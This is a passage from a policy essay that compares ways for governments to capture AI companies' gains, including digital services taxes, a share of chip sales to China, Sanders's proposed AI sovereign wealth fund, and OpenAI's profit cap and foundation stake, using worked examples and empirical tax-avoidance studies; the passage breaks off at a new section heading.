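Because a profit tax is neutral, it lets a government share the gains from AI without discouraging its use. A government that wants to protect jobs can use the tax only to raise money for retraining or other support.

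### Digital services taxes

Several countries already tax the revenue of large technology companies. Since 2020, the United Kingdom has charged a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 30% more than officials had forecast. Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in the United Kingdom, and Amazon raised its charges to British sellers by 2%, so customers bore at least part of the cost.

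The British tax also takes profit into account for companies with low margins. Instead of paying 2% of its taxed revenue, a company can choose to pay a rate equal to 0.8 times its operating margin. A company with a 1% margin would then pay 0.8% of its taxed revenue, and a company with a loss would pay nothing. The same option in an AI levy would have exempted Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 and given companies a reason to report lower margins.

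The United States believes these taxes discriminate against its companies. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated the taxes of several countries, including France and the United Kingdom. It decided on 25% tariffs but suspended them while countries negotiated the OECD deal. President Trump ordered officials to renew the investigations in 2025. According to Wossnig, by June 2026 Canada had repealed its tax, India had dropped its version and Italy had agreed to reform its own. Press reports described the British tax as a likely concession, while France was trying to raise its rate despite American warnings.

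### A share of chip sales to China

The US government has tried to take a share of AI revenue. In August 2025, the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China in return for export licenses. The sales were easy to identify because each required a license. But the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation to implement the agreement. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chips, so there was little revenue to share.

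In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the US government received 25%. The following month, he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers would pass through the United States, so the government could collect its share as an import duty.

A tariff applies to the declared value of the chips, which a seller can lower by charging separately for other things. Under a 25% tariff, a seller that charged $20,000 for a chip and $10,000 for a support contract, instead of $30,000 for the chip, would owe $2,500 less.

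## Taking shares instead of measuring profit

A government can also take shares in an AI company instead of part of its yearly profit or revenue. If the public owns half the shares, it receives half of every dividend, and half the price if somebody buys the company, without anyone having to calculate the year's profit first.

The data center's profit was $0.2 billion if its chips last three years and $1.2 billion if they last six, so a 25% profit tax would raise either $50 million or $300 million. If the public instead holds half the shares and the data center pays its owners $1 billion, the public gets $500 million under either assumption.

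Shares can also gain value while the company reports losses, as Anthropic's did in 2026. But a stake is a share of everything the owners receive, including the normal return on their capital and profit from products unrelated to AI, so it captures much more than AI-attributable profit.

Someone still has to decide which companies must hand over shares and which of their businesses count as AI, and then count the shares. The counting is easy. For the public to hold a fraction *f* of a company that has N shares, the company issues this many new ones:

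new shares = N × f / (1 − f)

A company with 100 million shares would issue about 5.3 million new shares for a 5% stake and 100 million for a 50% stake. The company pays no cash, but its existing shareholders bear the cost, because a 50% levy reduces the value of a $100 share to about $50.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan of this kind, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. The bill would require each qualifying company to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% of the total. Coy reports in *The Big Disagreement* that Sanders proposed it after seeing an article by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

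#### The $200 million threshold

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million of gross receipts a year from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a number the Treasury would adjust every year. Companies under common control would count as one, so a group couldn't get below the threshold by creating subsidiaries.

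Some of these receipts would be hard to classify. Chips count if they "will be used" in an AI data center or to train or run models at scale, so a chipmaker would need to know its customers' plans. A business also qualifies if its activities are "related to" one of the four categories. Meta uses its own AI models to choose advertisements, and the bill leaves unclear whether the company's advertising revenue would count.

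The full tax also applies as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A company worth $4 billion owes nothing if its AI receipts are $199 million, but if they are $201 million it owes half its stock, which costs its shareholders $2 billion. A company near the threshold would therefore have a strong reason to delay a contract until January or to call its AI something else. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the tax would probably reach beyond the industry's leading firms. The exact threshold hardly matters for the leading firms. Anthropic took in $17 billion in one quarter, and no plausible relabeling would bring it under $200 million a year.

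#### Separating AI from everything else

A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and the public would take half of only the AI business. The AI company could not own shares in companies in other kinds of business, lend to them, share directors with them or be owned by one.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares this with separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense. The objection is strong because Microsoft's chief executive has already said that AI blurs the boundaries between products, and large companies usually need a year or more to split off even a largely independent division.

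The separation again raises the problem of dividing shared assets, this time as a single decision with a great deal of money at stake. Suppose a search company's AI business is worth $300 billion if it takes the search records with it and $200 billion if it has to rent them. The public's half would be worth $150 billion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. The owners lose half of whatever goes into the AI company and keep all of what stays outside, so they would leave out as much as they could. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the separation, but the bill has no rule for dividing such assets. It is also unclear what happens if a company misses the deadline, since the tax falls on a separate AI company that wouldn't exist yet.

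#### The claim on new shares

If the company kept issuing shares, the public's stake would shrink. If private holders and the fund each had 100 million shares, issuing another 100 million to staff would cut the public's stake from half to a third. The bill therefore requires the company to give the fund one new share for every share it issues to anyone else, including employees. The fund would receive the existing mix of share classes, so founders couldn't keep control by giving it non-voting shares.

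The matching rule protects the fund's stake but makes raising money expensive. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares, making it worth $110 billion. The fund still owns half, so its stake rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, although it paid nothing. The new investors' shares must be worth the $10 billion they paid, so the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion.

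The company could avoid this by borrowing, because the tax applies only to stock and partnership interests. Lenders would then get their money before any shareholder, including the public. The tax probably also wouldn't apply to a contract that pays an investor a percentage of revenue.

#### Customer reports

Businesses that buy a lot of AI would have to report their purchases to the tax authority and name the seller. The bill's summary, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the threshold at $25 million. The bill itself uses a threshold from the tax code that rises with inflation and already exceeds $30 million.

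Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the article that inspired the bill, that taxpayers comply better when someone else reports on them. A seller with $300 million of revenue from thousands of small customers wouldn't appear in any of these reports. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz would also let officials use what a company tells investors, customers and journalists about its AI. Such statements are poor evidence of how much money AI saved but much better evidence that a company sells AI, which is most of what officials need to know here.

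A company that doesn't file a return would owe $1 million, which is trivial for a company of this size. The penalty for underpaying is more serious because it raises the public's stake from 50% to 60%.

#### Moving abroad

A US AI company couldn't escape the bill by merging into a foreign one if its old shareholders owned more than half of the merged company. It would also count as American if its managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country.

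This rule covers a foreign company that acquires "substantially all" of the American company's property. It might not apply if a lab sold one promising model to a foreign company with the same shareholders. The tax authority would then have to argue about whether the price was fair, as it did with Amazon and Facebook.

#### The 5% payout

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care and housing. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to the summary. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for every US resident if Congress spent all of it on direct payments.

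Axios objects that the fund has no clear source for this cash, because it can't sell its shares. But the rule is only that no payout may "require" a sale, which seems to leave the fund's managers free to sell if they choose. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, assume that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence over the companies. The fund could also collect dividends or borrow against its holdings.

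Dividends would probably not cover the payout. If a company's shares cost 30 times its yearly profit, paying out all of that profit would give shareholders only 3.3% of what their shares are worth, and a company with losses may pay nothing. Selling 5% of the fund's shares every year would cover the payout, but the public's stake would drop from 50% to 30% in ten years. The fund would lose much of its influence, contrary to what Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest.

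Calculating the payout also requires valuing shares that don't trade on a market. The Treasury would use the latest sale price, an appraisal or another reasonable method. An error in the valuation would change how much the fund could pay that year, but not how much of the company the public owned.

### Pension savers and the courts

Axios also asks whether the levy would take from the people it is meant to help, since retirement accounts and public pension funds hold shares in these companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the cost would fall mainly on shareholders, who are best able to pay.

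The reply holds for most people if the fund really shares its value equally. A $7 trillion fund is worth about $20,600 per US resident. A teacher whose retirement account contains $15,000 of the affected shares would lose $7,500, much less than that. Only people with more than about $41,000 in these companies would lose more than their equal share of the fund. (This assumes that the companies are worth as much with the government as half-owner, which many investors would doubt.)

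Shareholders would also sue. The US government has to pay for property it takes but not for taxes it collects, and courts are more likely to treat a levy as a tax if it is paid in something interchangeable, such as money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think listed shares are close enough to cash, though they acknowledge that this is untested in court. A levy paid in an unlisted lab's shares would be harder to defend. If a court ruled that the levy was a taking, the government would owe the full market value of the shares.

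### Other plans for a public stake

| Plan | What the public or a charity gets | What somebody must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's Act | 50% once, then half of all new shares | AI receipts, the boundary of the AI business, number of shares |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | A minority stake, once | Which companies are AI firms, number of shares |
| Sam Altman, 2021 | 2.5% of large companies every year | Which companies are large enough, number of shares |
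| OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | 1–5% of OpenAI | Number of shares |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 | Everything above a limit on investors' returns | All payments to each investor |
| OpenAI's foundation, 2025 | About 26% of OpenAI | Number of shares and, for a bonus, their price |

Bearer-Friend and Polcz do not want the government to have a controlling interest. They leave the rate open and offer three forms of payment. A company could hand over the same mix of shares it already has. It could put its AI into a new entity and hand over part of that entity. Or it could issue a special kind of share, and the law would specify the votes, board seats and claim on profit that come with it.

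They warn that the new entity would give companies more room to manipulate the value of the public's shares, because no other outside shareholders would be watching. When the public owns the same shares as everyone else, a pension fund that seeks a good return also protects the public's money. Sanders's Act takes the same mix of shares, but from a newly separated company.

In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed that companies above a certain value pay 2.5% of their value every year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. He also proposed taxing private land at 2.5%, in cash. The share levy requires no definition of AI and little valuation, since 2.5% of a company's value in shares is 2.5% of its shares. Officials would have to estimate value only for unlisted companies near the threshold.

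If citizens kept all their shares, they would own half of each company after 28 years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz chose a one-time tax partly because even a low yearly tax would eventually give the public control of the companies.

#### The talks with OpenAI

OpenAI more recently proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that Altman met Sanders in June, soon after the senator announced his plan. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, Altman accepted some public ownership but not 50%.

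The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1–5%, which the company would donate to start the fund. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) gives a valuation of $850 billion, at which a 5% stake was worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per US resident. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each resident about $6 a year.

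A donated stake might also carry fewer rights. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a private deal to produce non-voting shares or a contract that a later administration could cancel. They suspect companies would want weaker regulation in return. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026), they call the voluntary approach a mistake. Unless the contract included a matching rule, the stake would also shrink as the company issued new shares. If OpenAI increased its number of shares by a quarter, a 5% stake would become 4%.

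In June 2026, President Trump spoke warmly of public stakes in AI companies and said they would make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. But at the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported little progress on the national wealth fund he had first suggested in February 2025. The administration was instead investing directly in companies in strategic sectors. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, points out that an executive order can't create a formal fund.

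### From OpenAI's profit cap to its foundation's shares

OpenAI had a scheme for sharing extreme profits long before these talks. In 2019 the nonprofit that ran OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Later investors were to have lower limits. Any returns above the limits belonged to the nonprofit.

Under this arrangement, someone would have had to add up everything each investor had ever received and compare the total with the investment, but no one would have had to calculate yearly profit or a normal return. Deciding what counted as a return would have been the difficult part. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and sold it computing power, so Microsoft could have received more than its limit by charging OpenAI more for computing.

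In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The table compares the two arrangements in a simplified case where investors put in $10 billion and can receive at most 100 times that, or $1 trillion. The case leaves out the warrant and keeps the foundation's share at 26%.

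| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |

The cap worked like the Windfall Clause, giving the nonprofit nothing in most outcomes and a huge sum in an extreme one. The shares are worth more to the nonprofit than the cap unless the owners receive more than about $1.35 trillion in total, and they are far easier to audit. Either way, the money goes to the foundation's charitable work, not to a public dividend.

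### Paying the owners in other ways

A public stake gives a company's private owners a new reason to take money out before it is paid as dividends. Suppose the same people own an AI lab and a cloud company that supplies it. While they own all of both, they gain nothing by having the cloud company charge the lab more. Once the public holds half the lab, a dollar of profit there is worth only 50 cents to them, while a dollar at the cloud company is still worth a dollar. This gives them as much reason to move profit out of the lab as a 50% tax on its profit would.

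Sanders's Act would stop the cloud company from owning the lab if it also had other business, and would ban shared directors between AI and non-AI companies. It wouldn't stop the same individuals from owning shares in both. But the fund would have seats on the lab's board, so its representatives could object to an overpriced contract before the lab signed it, whereas a tax auditor usually sees the contract years later. With a 5% stake and no votes, the government would have to rely on the other shareholders to object, even though they benefit from the overpriced contract in this case.

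Companies can also choose not to pay dividends. Amazon first sold shares to the public in 1997 and had still not paid a dividend as of 2025. Other companies return cash mainly by buying back their own shares. If the fund owns half of a company's 200 million shares and the company buys 20 million from private holders, the fund's stake rises to 56%, but it receives no cash unless it sells too. If the fund never sold, buybacks would gradually give it control of companies that had paid it nothing.

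### The government as shareholder

The public would also share in any losses. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in their value. The government couldn't lose an investment because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but if the fund lost half its value, the yearly payment would eventually fall from about $1,030 to $515. The bill averages the fund's value over only one year, and the fund, unlike Alaska's, would hold shares in a single industry.

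Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism is fairer to make of a stake that the government buys than of Sanders's fund, which would put no money into the companies. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company.

The government would also be regulating companies it partly owned. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," DeHaven says of the federal government. Suppose a safety regulator delays a new model and the lab's value falls by $100 billion. The fund loses $50 billion, which reduces its yearly payout by $2.5 billion, or about $7 a person. That loss is small for each voter, but it would matter to a government that depended on the fund to pay for health care.

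Sanders's answer is an independent commission of seven people who couldn't own shares in AI companies. It would manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even when this reduced profit. This weakens the conflict between owning the companies and regulating them, but the commission might also knowingly reduce the dividend. Because the commission would own half of every large lab, it would gain little when they undercut each other, though the bill forbids it from using its votes to coordinate the labs.

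In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that the concentration of wealth and power is AI's most urgent risk, but they prefer a different response. An ordinary tax paid in cash would avoid some of the problems with owning shares. Congress can change the tax rate without changing who runs the companies, and the government doesn't need a high share price to collect the tax. But a tax on profit would bring back the disputes over how to measure profit.

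### Companies that only use AI

Plans limited to AI companies wouldn't cover the call center, which buys AI but doesn't sell it. The public would own half of the company that supplies the AI but get no share of the call center's $3 million gain. A bank that trained a large model for its own staff might also owe nothing under Sanders's Act, because it would have no receipts from selling AI.

A levy in shares on all large companies would cover many of these users. Bearer-Friend and Polcz calculate that taking 2% of the stock of every company listed on US exchanges would raise $1 trillion, though they propose this for a reparations fund, not for AI. Like Altman's 2021 plan, such a levy would include banks and insurers that use AI to cut costs, and nobody would have to decide what counts as an AI business. But it would also take shares from companies that have gained nothing from AI, and the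 call center would still owe nothing if it is small and privately owned.

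## Which measures hold up when companies respond

Companies would try to reduce each kind of levy in a different way, which makes the measures hard to compare. One solution is to compare them using a single imagined group that makes the same moves under every levy.

### Three moves on paper

A hypothetical corporate group sells ordinary software and AI, and at first books all its profit in its home country. The table shows its annual results in billions of dollars.

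| | AI unit | Rest of the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Costs | −18 | −57 | −75 |
| Profit | 12 | 13 | 25 |

First, the group starts selling some of its AI inside ordinary software subscriptions, so $10 billion of AI revenue becomes software revenue and the AI unit's profit falls to $2 billion. Next, the group assigns $6 billion of shared costs, such as data centers and research staff, to the AI unit, which now reports a loss of $4 billion. Finally, the home company pays a $10 billion royalty to a foreign affiliate. The group charges the royalty to the home company as a whole, so the AI unit's loss stays the same but home-country profit falls to $15 billion.

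The next table shows how these moves affect five possible tax bases, in billions of dollars. Each tax is set at a rate that would raise $3 billion if the group changed nothing, and none gives refunds for losses.

| Tax base | At first | After bundling | After moving costs | After the royalty | Rate | Levy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI profit | 12 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 25% | 0 |
| AI revenue | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
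| Home-country profit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 12% | 1.8 |
| Worldwide profit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12% | 3.0 |
| Worldwide profit above a 10% margin | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20% | 3.0 |

The group still has the same customers, staff and products, but it no longer owes the levy on AI profit. An auditor who reversed only the bundling would find $6 billion of AI profit, and one who reversed only the new split of costs would find $2 billion. To get back to $12 billion, the auditor has to win both arguments. The group may have a reasonable case in each, because customers may like the bundle and AI may really use most of the data centers.

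The two worldwide measures don't change, but they include a lot of profit that doesn't come from selling AI. The AI unit earned 48% of the group's worldwide profit. Counting only profit above 10% of revenue raises the unit's share to just 60%, because it has $9 billion of such profit and the rest of the group has $6 billion.

If the group closed its AI unit, it would still owe $1.2 billion under the levy on profit above a 10% margin. A soft-drink company with the same revenue and profit would owe the full $3 billion, even if it sold no AI. These measures are robust largely because they do not distinguish AI from other business, and the first two moves depend on that distinction.

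### Moves that would still work

The group could also avoid the levies on worldwide profit, but it would have to change more than its accounts.

Suppose the law covers only groups with worldwide revenue above $60 billion. As with the Windfall Clause, the group could avoid paying by splitting into two independent companies, each with $50 billion of revenue. The split would be slow and expensive, but it would save $3 billion a year.

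Merging can reduce the tax base as well as splitting can if the levy applies to profit above a 10% margin. Suppose the group buys a grocery wholesaler with revenue of $150 billion and profit of $3 billion. Together they earn $28 billion on revenue of $250 billion, so only $3 billion is subject to the levy, 80% less than before the purchase. The law could apply the margin test to each business separately, but then the group could again choose how to divide its costs between them.

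A country can usually tax a group's worldwide profit only if the parent company is resident there. If the parent moved abroad after the royalty, the home country could tax $15 billion instead of $25 billion. Since 2004, US law has generally counted a new foreign parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it. That makes moving hard for an established company, but founders can still set up a new company abroad.

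A company can reduce what a public shareholding receives in a different way, by issuing new shares that are paid first. Suppose the public owns 5% of the group's shares and the group pays out all of its $25 billion profit, so the public receives $1.25 billion a year. The group then gives its private shareholders a new class of shares with a right to the first $20 billion of profit each year. The public still owns 5% of the ordinary shares, but only $5 billion is left for them, so it receives $250 million. If investors had paid full price for the new shares, the group would have the cash and the public would have lost nothing. A matching rule like the one in Sanders's Act would prevent the loss if it covered every new class of shares.

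### Turnover and profit in Pakistan

Tax records show how real companies respond, while the invented group shows only what could happen. One of the best studies, by Michael Best, Anne Brockmeyer, Henrik Kleven, Johannes Spinnewijn and Mazhar Waseem, uses the returns of every corporation that paid tax in Pakistan between 2006 and 2010. *Designing tax policy in high-evasion economies*, their article in Microeconomic Insights, describes the study.

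During most of those years, a Pakistani company owed 35% of its profit or 0.5% of its turnover (total sales), whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover:

0.5% / 35% = 1.43%

Suppose a company has turnover of $100 million and a true profit of $3 million. It should pay $1.05 million in tax. If it invents enough costs to report a profit of $1.43 million, it pays $500,000. Inventing more costs would save it nothing, because below that profit it is taxed on turnover instead. So if companies exaggerate their costs, unusually many of them should report a profit of around 1.43% of turnover.

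When the turnover tax rate doubled to 1% in 2010, the two taxes became equal at a profit margin of 2.86%, and the cluster of companies moved there. Newer companies that paid a reduced profit tax rate of 20% clustered at 2.5%, as the same formula predicts. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for profit margins that follow the tax law so closely. The turnover tax was also too small to make many companies cut their real output.

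The economists estimate that companies evaded less under the turnover tax than under the profit tax, by as much as 60–70% of corporate income. In their model, replacing the profit tax entirely with a turnover tax could raise revenue by up to 74% without lowering companies' total profit.

Those numbers wouldn't carry over to the United States. Pakistan had fewer than 30,000 corporations filing returns and few audits, so a company could often invent costs without anyone noticing. A large AI company is more likely to use a legal royalty or a defensible split of shared costs. But the main reason for the result applies in both countries. A company can lower its reported profit by enlarging any of many deductions, but to hide sales it usually has to hide them from its customers too.

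### Reports from outsiders in Denmark

Henrik Kleven and four colleagues tested the value of outside records in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Danish officials thoroughly audited a random half of a group of more than 40,000 people. People had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other outsider had already reported to the tax authority, compared with roughly 40% of the income that no one else had reported.

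A year later, officials sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income that outsiders reported, such as wages. People were apparently already honest about their wages because lying about them was pointless even without the threat of an audit.

Although the experiment covered individuals and audits don't find everything, it helps explain why AI profit did so badly in the test. The group itself reports how much of a software subscription is for AI, how much of a data center the AI unit uses and what the royalty is worth, and no outsider knows the true amounts. Customers do know how much they paid for the subscription.

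A paper trail is also useful only if officials check it. Spain monitors companies more closely once their reported revenue passes €6 million, and many report just under that amount. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) find that more companies do this in industries where sales leave more records, and conclude that records and monitoring make each other more effective. Companies with traceable sales would have no special reason to avoid attention if officials never compared the records with tax returns.

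### What companies do near a threshold

Most AI levies would exempt small companies, so they would need a threshold. British companies must register for VAT when their sales pass a threshold, which was £85,000 at the time of *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, a study by Liu, Lockwood and colleagues. The study used records on 968,353 companies from 2004 to 2014. The number of extra companies just below the threshold was about 1.4 times the number normally found in each £1,000 range of sales there.

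However, 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered anyway. A registered company can reclaim the VAT on its own purchases, and its business customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them, so a company that sells to other businesses may gain by registering. Among companies that were unlikely to register voluntarily, clustering was almost three times as strong in the industries that sold most to consumers as in those that sold least.

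Some companies near the threshold seem to hold back their growth instead of hiding sales. In a later study, Liu, Lockwood and Tam judge that this slowdown is likely to be real. A badly placed AI threshold could therefore reduce economic output as well as tax revenue.

Larger companies can divide themselves. When Japan introduced a 3% VAT in 1989, companies with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a simplified formula. It assumed that purchases made up 80% of a company's sales, so the company owed 3% of the other 20%. A manufacturer whose true value added was 35% of sales gained the difference:

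3% × (35% − 20%) × 500 million yen = 2.25 million yen, or about $15,000 a year

Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared new companies in Japanese corporate groups before and after the reform and found that the tax had influenced the founding of 10.7–12.7% of them. Most of the response came within 18 months of the law taking effect. Groups often turned their transport divisions into separate companies, and newspapers reported that a producer of television advertisements had split into four. Japan had rules against this kind of splitting, but companies could easily get around them by arranging the new company's ownership and financing.

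Some multinationals keep their revenue below a threshold even when crossing it would trigger only a reporting requirement, not a tax. Since 2016, groups with revenue of at least €750 million have had to give tax authorities a confidential report on their business in each country. *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) found that the number of groups just below the threshold had risen by more than 20% by 2018. A later version, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, finds a stronger response among private companies and those with more aggressive tax planning.

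This avoidance probably matters little for the total. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) cites an estimate that groups with revenue above €750 million account for about 95% of the profit that multinationals shift to tax havens. A group with $100 billion of revenue can't get below that threshold by delaying a few contracts.

A levy can also reduce the incentive by exempting the same amount of revenue for every company. If a 3% levy applies to all the revenue of any company with more than $200 million, a company's bill jumps from nothing to $6 million when it crosses the threshold. If the levy applies only to revenue above $200 million, a company with $201 million owes $30,000. Owners could still gain by splitting a large company, because each new company would get its own exemption, worth up to $6 million a year.

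### The measures side by side

The ratings in the table are judgments. Delay means the time from the end of the year until the amount is fairly settled.

| Measure | Accuracy | Robustness | Data needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own estimate | Possibly good, but nobody can check it | Very low | Profit in an imagined year without AI | A year, plus disputes |
| A statistical estimate | Fair for the average company, poor for one company | Fairly high if no company's answers affect its own bill | AI use and profit at thousands of companies | Years |
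| National labor share | Low, because it has many causes | High against transfer prices, lower against relabeled pay | National accounts | Months, plus revisions |
| Profit of the AI unit | Fair for sellers, none for users | Very low; the whole base disappears in the test | Separate AI accounts and a rule for shared costs | Years |
| Economic rent | Low, because it includes old monopoly profit | Fair for a cash-flow tax, lower if capital needs a valuation | Cash flows, or the capital stock and required return | A year, plus disputes |
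| Home-country profit | Low | Fairly low; the test removes 40% | Tax returns and transfer prices | Over a decade in some large cases |
| Worldwide profit | Low | High, except against splitting and moving the parent | The group's accounts | About a year |
| Profit above a company's own past average | Fair at first, worse each year | Fair | Accounts from before AI | About a year |
| Royalty at a norm price | Low, because it follows use | High for standard products, low for AI models | Quantities and outside prices | Months, if a market exists |
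| AI revenue | Fair for AI sold, poor for profit | Fair; the test removes a third | Invoices and a definition of AI | Months |
| Tokens or computing power | Low | Fair, because the provider controls how it counts | Server logs | Months |
| Public shareholding | Low, because it covers every source of profit | High for the number of shares, lower for the payout | Share register | Almost none for the count, years for the cash |

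Some of the ratings would depend on how a law was written. For example, AI revenue would be a much less robust measure if the law counted only products with "AI" in their name.

### A profit tax with a revenue minimum

A government could copy Pakistan and charge the invented group 25% of its AI profit or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Before bundling, the group would owe $3 billion, based on its profit. After bundling, it would owe $600 million, based on its revenue, because the charge on its profit would be only $500 million. Assigning more costs to the AI unit would not lower the bill further, since costs don't affect the charge on revenue.

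The minimum stops the second move, but the group has still avoided 80% of the levy. Raising the minimum to 8% of revenue would leave the group's initial levy at $3 billion and raise what it owes after all three moves to $1.6 billion. But a reseller with a 5% profit margin would owe more than its whole profit. The closer the minimum is to what profitable companies should pay, the more the tax works like an ordinary revenue levy.

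Letting companies deduct past minimum payments from later profit tax would soften this. A lab that paid $900 million of minimum tax over several years of losses, and then owed $1.5 billion on its first profit, would pay $600 million that year. The minimum would then be an early payment of profit tax for a lab that eventually succeeds, and a dividend could start sooner.

Pakistan also collects a minimum VAT at the border (International Growth Centre, *Is Minimum the Maximum*, 2026). Importers that don't manufacture anything paid an extra 2%, later 3%, of the value of their goods on arrival. With a standard VAT rate of 16%, the extra 2% equals the tax on a markup of 12.5%, so an importer saves nothing by reporting a markup below that.

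A similar rule could apply to royalties. If the home country collected 12% of the invented group's $10 billion royalty as the money left the country, it would receive $1.2 billion, the same amount it lost under its 12% levy on home-country profit. But tax treaties often cap such charges at a lower rate, and the group might avoid the charge by paying its affiliate for "support services" instead.

### Matching sellers' returns with customers' reports

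The Danish results suggest asking AI customers to report what they buy, as Sanders's Act would. Suppose businesses required to report paid the invented group $24 billion for AI. If the group hid some of its sales and declared AI revenue of $20 billion, a computer could find the missing $4 billion at once.

Bundling would defeat this check. If $10 billion of AI is now invoiced as a software subscription, customers will honestly report $14 billion of AI purchases, and the group's $20 billion will look complete. Customers can confirm what they paid and how the invoice was labeled, but not how the seller should have divided the price. Danish employers could report wages accurately partly because everyone already agreed on what a wage was.

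VAT gives business customers a reason to insist on correct labels, because they can reclaim the tax shown on an invoice. An AI levy that they could reclaim in the same way would collect nothing from them.

Customer reports would therefore work best with a tax on all of a seller's revenue, or one with a fixed rule for bundles. For example, the law could treat a bundle as AI if AI makes up more than a fifth of the combined price of its parts when sold separately. Companies would then design bundles to fall just below that threshold, but officials could at least check the separate prices.

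### Dividing worldwide profit by sales

The third combination starts with worldwide profit and divides it among countries by customer location. If 40% of the invented group's sales are to customers in its home country, that country can tax 40% of $25 billion, or $10 billion. None of the three moves changes this amount, and neither does moving the parent abroad.

Governments already hold some of the data. Hugger lists what large groups report for each country, including revenue from outsiders and from affiliates, profit, tax, employees and physical assets. But the reports show where a group books its sales, which may not be where its customers are. Under the OECD's terms, governments should use the reports to help choose whom to audit and should not use them to divide up profit by formula.

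The reports seem to have had a modest effect. Hugger compared companies above and below the reporting threshold and found that reporting raised effective tax rates by about one percentage point. Total tax payments did not rise, perhaps because the companies did less business or used up old losses. The added information made some avoidance riskier but didn't change the rules for where profit belongs.

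A European Union directive now requires large multinationals to publish their revenue, profit, taxes and employees by country (Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta, 2026, *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*). Publishing these figures would let journalists and researchers, as well as tax officials, check a formula's results.

Dividing profit among countries by sales also has a weakness. If the invented group bought the grocery wholesaler and all the wholesaler's customers were abroad, the home country's share of total sales would drop from 40% to 16%. The home country could then tax only $4.5 billion of profit, even though the combined group would earn more than the original group did.

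A government that wanted to narrow the base to AI could multiply worldwide profit by AI's share of revenue. For the invented group, that gives 30% of $25 billion, or $7.5 billion. Bundling would reduce it to $5 billion, while the shared costs and the royalty would have no effect. This formula assumes AI earns the same margin as everything else, which is why it gives $7.5 billion instead of $12 billion. Still, the base shrinks by a third in the test instead of disappearing, and an auditor would have only one boundary to check.

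### Taxing all profit instead

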